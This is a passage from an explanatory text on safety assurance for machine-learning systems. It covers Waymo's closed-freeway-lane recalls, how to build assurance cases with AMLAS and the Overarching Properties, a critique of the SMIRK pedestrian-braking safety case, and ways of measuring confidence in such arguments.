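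An indicator based on an assumption can give an earlier warning. In the example of the new timetable, the number of approaches with glare would rise from about 20 a month to 200, and the operator would see the change within days, without waiting for missed signs. For aircraft, EASA suggests using the process for certification maintenance requirements, which are scheduled checks for hidden failures. Guidance for other fields of aviation still has to be written.

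### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the US, found a failure through its monitoring process and made a correction, but the same kind of failure occurred again. Waymo describes the first incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving |
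| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software of all its driverless cars, and begins to return to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars Waymo from the state's freeways |
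| 19 November | Waymo files two further recalls |

The autumn figures come from recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The DMV based its order partly on an incident on 5 November, when three cars entered a closed section of Route 101. The next day another car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo called such episodes "largely isolated incidents", but *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the DMV saw a pattern that earlier corrections hadn't fixed. The DMV's description is more convincing, because there were at least 13 entries before the June update and 11 afterwards. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

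Waymo's filing, dated 2 July, gives two causes. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and some gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. An out-of-distribution detector might help with the recognition failures if the scenes looked unusual enough, but not with a car that recognised the cones and drove between them to avoid another hazard. The update was meant to correct both causes and to make cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

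The numbers don't show whether the update made entries less frequent, because that depends on how many closed lanes the cars encountered. A useful safety performance indicator would be entries per closed lane encountered, with separate figures for planned and unplanned closures. Waymo would also have to find the encounters that its cars didn't recognise, for example by comparing their routes with road agencies' records.

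Other Waymo recalls also involve what the car did after detecting something:

- NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its red lights were still flashing.
- NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars on faster roads that detected a flooded lane and slowed down but might not stop.
- The other November recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions, but the officer was then temporarily hidden from view. Waymo finished that update on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

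The school-bus correction may have failed as well. Claims Journal reports that federal investigators are examining whether the update worked, since most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. A software update is a new version of the system, so developers need evidence from operation that it has removed the failure before they close the case.

When Rivers reported on the closed-lane recall on 30 November, Waymo had no permanent correction and was keeping its 4,488 cars off freeways. This is a very broad restriction of the ODD. Excluding only construction zones would interrupt far fewer journeys, but the cars would have to recognise those zones reliably, which they had failed to do. A freeway ban is easy to enforce because a map shows where the freeways are. Before lifting its order, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction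 zones and emergency vehicles.

Potter reports Waymo's figures as 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injuries. The closed-lane incidents don't contradict these figures, since Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. But the crash record couldn't have revealed the problem, because a car that drives through a construction zone when the workers happen to be elsewhere only adds crash-free miles.

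Waymo's safety record matters to the decision about freeways. If its cars are also much safer than human drivers on freeways, banning them there could cause more injuries than it prevents, because some passengers would travel with human drivers instead. But the figures cover all of Waymo's driverless miles, including those on city streets, so they don't establish how safe the cars are on freeways. They also average the risk over everyone, while this failure mainly endangers road workers, who are on foot in lanes they have been told are closed.

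## Building the argument from hazards to evidence

By the time the sign detector is ready for approval, its developers should have a list of hazards, an FMEA, a fault tree, several datasets, test results and a plan for monitoring it in service. An assessor could read all of these and still not know whether together they show that the system is safe. An assurance case, which engineers often call a safety case, is the written argument that connects them. ISO/PAS 8800 requires one for AI in road vehicles.

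*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *claim* as a statement that is either true or false, such as "The crew can see when the alert is unavailable." *Evidence*, such as a test report, establishes a fact that people can trust. The *argument* is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. A claim also needs a *context*, the conditions in which it is supposed to hold. A *counter-argument*, or defeater, is a reason to doubt the claim, the evidence or the argument connecting them.

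### A short case for missed signs

Here is a short assurance case for the sign detector. The evidence is invented, and a real case would have many more claims.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The missed-sign hazard is acceptably controlled |
| Context | The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots in daylight and clear visibility. The system only alerts the crew, who still look for signs themselves |
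| Argument | The ML constituent and the other equipment each stay within their share of the safety objective, and the crew knows when there is no alert to rely on |
| Claim about the constituent | It misses at most 2 signs in 10,000 |
| Dataset | Video of 15,000 independent approaches at 40 airports, which the developers never used to train or choose a model |
| Test result | The final constituent confirmed every sign in time, which supports the claim with 95 per cent confidence |
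| Claim about other equipment | Hardware failures stay within the rest of the limit, as the fault tree shows |
| Claim about the crew | Pilots in a simulator trial noticed the "sign alert unavailable" message |
| Counter-argument | All 40 airports are in southern Europe. Farther north the sun stays low for longer, so glare may be more common |
| Response | Restrict the context to southern airports until the developers have recordings from northern ones |

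The counter-argument is that the claim could be false in Norway even if the dataset and the test result are both accurate. Writing this doubt down forces the developers either to collect more evidence or to claim less.

The context also needs evidence. If crews came to rely on the alert, the hazard's minor rating might no longer hold, and the main claim could be false even if the constituent met its limit.

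### Where a failure mode can drop out of AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York developed a method for building such a case alongside the model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* divides the work into six stages. Each stage ends with a piece of argument built from a template, and together these pieces form the safety case for the ML constituent, which AMLAS calls an ML component. The table's last column gives examples of how a failure mode of the sign detector could be lost.

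| Stage | What it hands on | How a failure mode can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The safety requirements that the constituent must meet | Nobody listed late alerts as a hazard, so no requirement covers them |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable performance and robustness requirements for the model | A limit on missed images replaces the limit on missed signs, so nothing restricts runs of misses |
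| 3. Data | Data requirements, three datasets and a log of how the developers made them | Nobody asks for images of wet tarmac |
| 4. Learning | The chosen model, a log of decisions and the developers' own test results | The developers choose the model with the best average, although another handles low sun better |
| 5. Verification | Results from independent tests on data the developers haven't seen | The testers report only overall recall, which hides the misses in front of red vehicles |
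| 6. Deployment | Results from the whole system and a log of expected errors | The test scenarios include only clean, unobstructed signs |

AMLAS begins by explicitly assuming that the safety engineers have defined the constituent's requirements correctly. The evidence for that belongs in the safety case for the wider system, so an assessor who read only the AMLAS case could miss a hazard that the engineers had failed to identify. Hawkins and colleagues partly address this in the second stage, which requires developers to analyse the safety of the model's outputs and report any new failure modes back to the system's safety engineers.

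Timing requirements are easy to overlook between stages. Meeting a requirement to confirm a sign within 1.2 seconds depends on the aircraft's computer, so developers cannot fully test it on the model alone. AMLAS therefore allows them to leave such a requirement out of the model's requirements if they explain why and the system's engineers deal with it. If each team assumes the other is responsible for the requirement, neither tests for late alerts.

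Developers train the model on one of the three datasets and test their own versions on another. Independent testers keep the third hidden from the developers. It should include difficult combinations of conditions.

Even when a test set is well separated, its results are only as reliable as its labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three eye specialists labelled retinal scans. When the researchers replaced the specialists' majority vote with labels the same specialists had agreed on through discussion, the same model's errors fell by 30 per cent. An assessor therefore needs to know who labelled the test images and how they resolved disagreements.

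### SMIRK's requirements and test results

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six AMLAS stages to the system's machine-learning component and published the code, the data and the complete safety case. Few companies would publish this much, so this is a rare chance to check a safety argument against its evidence.

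A radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder compares the detection with the training images and rejects it if it differs too much from them. If the detection also passes a final check with simple rules, the car brakes. The operational design domain is a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

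Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, they may die, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes for something that isn't a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking, the result can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to prevent it. They refined these hazards into requirements for the constituent, including the four below. Engineers from a separate company, who had not developed the model, ran the verification tests on about 209,000 images.

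| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | Network with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect pedestrians within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone makes too many false detections to meet the requirement for them, so SMIRK needs the autoencoder. But with the autoencoder, it fails the requirement on sequences. Borg and colleagues report a pass because they use a failure limit of 3 per cent in their results table, whereas the requirement is that 99 per cent of sequences succeed. They don't explain the difference.

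The 93 per cent figure is weakly linked to the hazard. Borg and colleagues took it from an illustrative performance requirement in the AMLAS guidance. They say they validated it in a feasibility study and in system tests, but they give no calculation connecting it to an acceptable number of accidents. A reader can trace the requirement back to the missed-pedestrian hazard but can't see why the limit is 93 per cent rather than 99.

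### The construction worker in SMIRK's test data

The autoencoder raised the number of missed pedestrian images within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues report both figures but don't comment on the increase. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 were images of the only man in the verification data, a construction worker. The autoencoder's training images showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the worker may have looked too different from them.

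The overall miss rate of 3.2 per cent is within the 7 per cent limit. But the verification data contains only three pedestrians, and the totals suggest that each appears in about a third of the close-range images. If so, SMIRK missed one of them, the construction worker, in about 9 per cent of his images. SMIRK must also identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues checked one group in detail, children, whom they considered the most difficult, and found a miss rate of only 0.81 per cent within 50 metres.

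The effect on braking could be greater than 9 per cent. Once the autoencoder rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the approach, so one rejected image can prevent braking.

There might be a good argument for accepting these misses, because a driver can brake for a missed pedestrian but can't prevent ghost braking. However, the safety case doesn't address this failure mode, even though it appears in the test results. The case would have to include that argument, with the actual numbers, and an explanation of why road workers should bear most of the added risk.

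Tests of the whole system didn't reveal it either. Borg and colleagues selected 25 scenarios with pedestrians from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions, using a method that aims to include every pair of conditions at least once. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25, including the four with the construction worker. In two scenarios the car still hit the pedestrian, once at almost full speed, because the person started only 15 to 20 metres away. Both count as passes because the test was whether SMIRK began to brake.

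Borg and colleagues are open about other gaps:

- Nothing appears in the simulator unless somebody adds it, so the network saw very few objects that weren't pedestrians. The training data included only one such object, a cylinder.
- The autoencoder is unreliable at close range, so SMIRK doesn't use it within 10 metres.
- The network is less accurate when a pedestrian is only partly in view.
- Every simulated pedestrian has the same radar signature.
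- Industrial partners worried about liability, so the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what. An assessor would normally want that record to check that the testers were independent.

"Ergo, SMIRK is Safe" says that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Its conclusion that the evidence is sufficient applies only to the narrow simulated operational design domain, and the results for the construction worker and the image sequences cast doubt on it even there.

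### Overarching Properties and the runway-alignment system

An argument can also follow the properties a system should have, instead of the stages of development. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, do this in a report for the FAA. They work for General Electric's successor companies, and their report isn't FAA policy. They use the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative for software that existing standards don't cover well:

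- *Intent* means that the developers' definition of what the system should do is correct and complete, compared with what people want from it.
- *Correctness* means that the system does what that definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity* means that any part of the system the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

The example is a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft's nose pointing along the runway after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings feed three separate perception subsystems, each with an input filter and a neural network. Each network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle at which it is pointing. The flight management system combines the estimates and tells the autopilot how to steer. Paul and colleagues assume level A, a stricter level than EASA or the draft industry standard would currently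 allow for a learned component.

They identified six failure conditions and state that the list isn't exhaustive:

| Level | Loss of function | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | The aircraft loses sideways steering | The system steers incorrectly |
| Perception subsystems | None of the three supplies steering corrections | Their combined corrections are dangerously misleading |
| Neural network | The filter blocks an out-of-distribution input, so the network gives no output | Noise, tilt or stretching that the training data didn't include causes a wrong answer |

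The four in the first two rows are all catastrophic. A seventh problem is that even a good network will sometimes give a wrong answer to an ordinary image, which doesn't fit the usual idea of a failure. Paul and colleagues treated any behaviour of the network that could lead to a hazard as a failure condition, including this one.

Innocuity was the hardest property to argue for, because engineers can't pick out the parts of a neural network that no requirement explains. Paul and colleagues therefore have engineers identify every behaviour of the constituent that could contribute to a hazard and write a requirement to control each one, either in the constituent or in the equipment that receives its output. They argue that if these requirements control every harmful behaviour, no part of the network can have an unacceptable effect.

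The reasoning is valid if the list of harmful behaviours is complete, but Paul and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove. Innocuity therefore depends, like an FMEA, on whether somebody has thought of the failure.

Two of their requirements show what controlling a failure can involve. To handle noisy or distorted images, the training data must include every known variation that could affect the output, except deliberate attacks. To handle wrong answers in operation, the flight management system must announce a failure when all three networks give different answers for ten cycles in a row. This would not catch the same mistake made by two or three networks.

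The example also has a gap that an Intent argument ought to expose. Paul and colleagues list a requirement for the system to calculate the aircraft's angle to the runway, but none for it to calculate the distance from the centre line, even though an aircraft could point straight down the runway while rolling along its edge. They also set no limit on the error in the angle. The requirements are only illustrations, but an omission like the missing distance could carry through to the tests.

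The report also doesn't supply evidence that its premises hold. The network's training images are simulated and show one runway from a camera on the right wing, but the proposed design has three cameras in different places. On the test images, the network's error score was four to six times as high at night as in other conditions. That score combines the errors in distance and angle, so it doesn't show how far the aircraft might drift. Paul and colleagues list the failure probabilities of learned models among the open questions.

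A system can also cause harm when it does exactly what people wanted. Khlaaf argues that AI developers often confuse safety with meeting the system's intent. In the earlier example of an aircraft crossing a runway, the sign detector gives a correct alert and the crew brakes in the path of a landing aircraft. The alert is required behaviour, so the definition of innocuity doesn't cover it. Paul and colleagues' broad definition of a failure condition would cover it if the system's safety assessment included the scenario.

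### Whether assurance cases invite confirmation bias

People who write an assurance case are trying to show that a system is safe, so they may look harder for evidence of safety than for evidence against it. Reviewers can make the same mistake because they start with a claim of safety and documents chosen to support it.

SMIRK fits this worry well. The team had independent testers, formal inspections of its requirements and data specification, and peer review. The published tables still contain a looser limit than the requirement allows and a large rise in missed pedestrians that nobody discusses. Each result was better than the limit beside it, which may be why people didn't look further. But ordinary oversights would look the same, and a single example can't show that writing an assurance case made either mistake more likely.

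It also helps answer the objection. Outsiders can find these problems because Borg and colleagues published the requirements, the composition of each dataset and the results for each group of pedestrians. A certificate stating that SMIRK had passed its tests would have left all of this out. Replacing the assurance case with a checklist wouldn't remove the bias, because developers who complete a checklist may also look only for evidence that they comply.

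A more direct remedy is to make somebody responsible for attacking the argument. According to Paul and colleagues, Späth and others did something like this in 2025, when they applied the Overarching Properties to three machine-learning systems and used defeaters to examine doubts about the arguments. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check each case before approval. The critic also needs a different task from the testers, such as finding the group of people the system treats worst. Independence alone isn't enough, since SMIRK's testers were independent too.

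To measure the bias, researchers could give several teams the same system with hidden flaws. Some teams would write a case that the system is safe and others a case that it is unsafe, and the researchers would count the flaws each team found. SMIRK had no such comparison, so it does not show how large the bias is or how much a designated critic would help.

### Why confidence is hard to measure

Suppose a main claim depends on ten supporting claims, and an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If all the doubts have one cause, such as a possibly unrepresentative dataset, the chance is 95 per cent. If no two of the claims could be false together, the chance is 50 per cent. The same ten judgements are therefore consistent with any overall confidence from 50 to 95 per cent, and the assessor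 also has to allow for hazards that none of the claims cover.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose calculating confidence while the system is running. Their Bayesian network for a self-parking car combines current conditions, such as fog and light, with doubts about the data, the model's robustness and the adequacy of testing. It estimates how likely the object detector is to behave correctly, and gives a variance that shows how uncertain the estimate is. A similar calculation for the sign detector could give a lower score at dusk than at noon, which a fixed assurance case can't do.

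Like an ODD monitor, the calculation can't account for a condition that nobody has listed. A score of 98 per cent could also look more scientific than the judgements behind it justify.

AMLAS expresses confidence in words rather than numbers. Hawkins and colleagues mark the points where a reader has to trust the data or the training process, and require a separate argument for each. This shows an assessor what to investigate. For the sign detector, knowing that the case depends on recordings from southern airports is probably more useful than an overall confidence of 80 per cent. Numbers are more useful lower in the argument, for claims about things developers can count, such as missed signs in 15,000 approaches.

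### Cases for models that keep changing

Traditional safety cases assume that engineers know a system's boundaries and that the system stays the same after approval. The sign detector meets these conditions fairly well because it performs one task and its weights are frozen. Lee and colleagues argue that generative AI often doesn't meet them. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training, there may be no agreed right answer to test against, and an outside supplier may update the model without notice.

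One solution is a comparative argument, which claims that the new system is no worse than the existing one. An airline that wants to use a language model to summarise maintenance reports could compare how often the model and experienced staff leave out an unrepaired defect. This avoids having to define a perfect summary. But nobody may have established that the staff's error rate was acceptable, so a model that matches it isn't necessarily safe.

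Lee and colleagues also want developers to link claims to current measurements and update the case as the system changes. The airline would therefore need to repeat the comparison whenever the supplier changes the model, before mechanics rely on the new version. If the supplier doesn't announce its updates, the airline can't know when its evidence is out of date.
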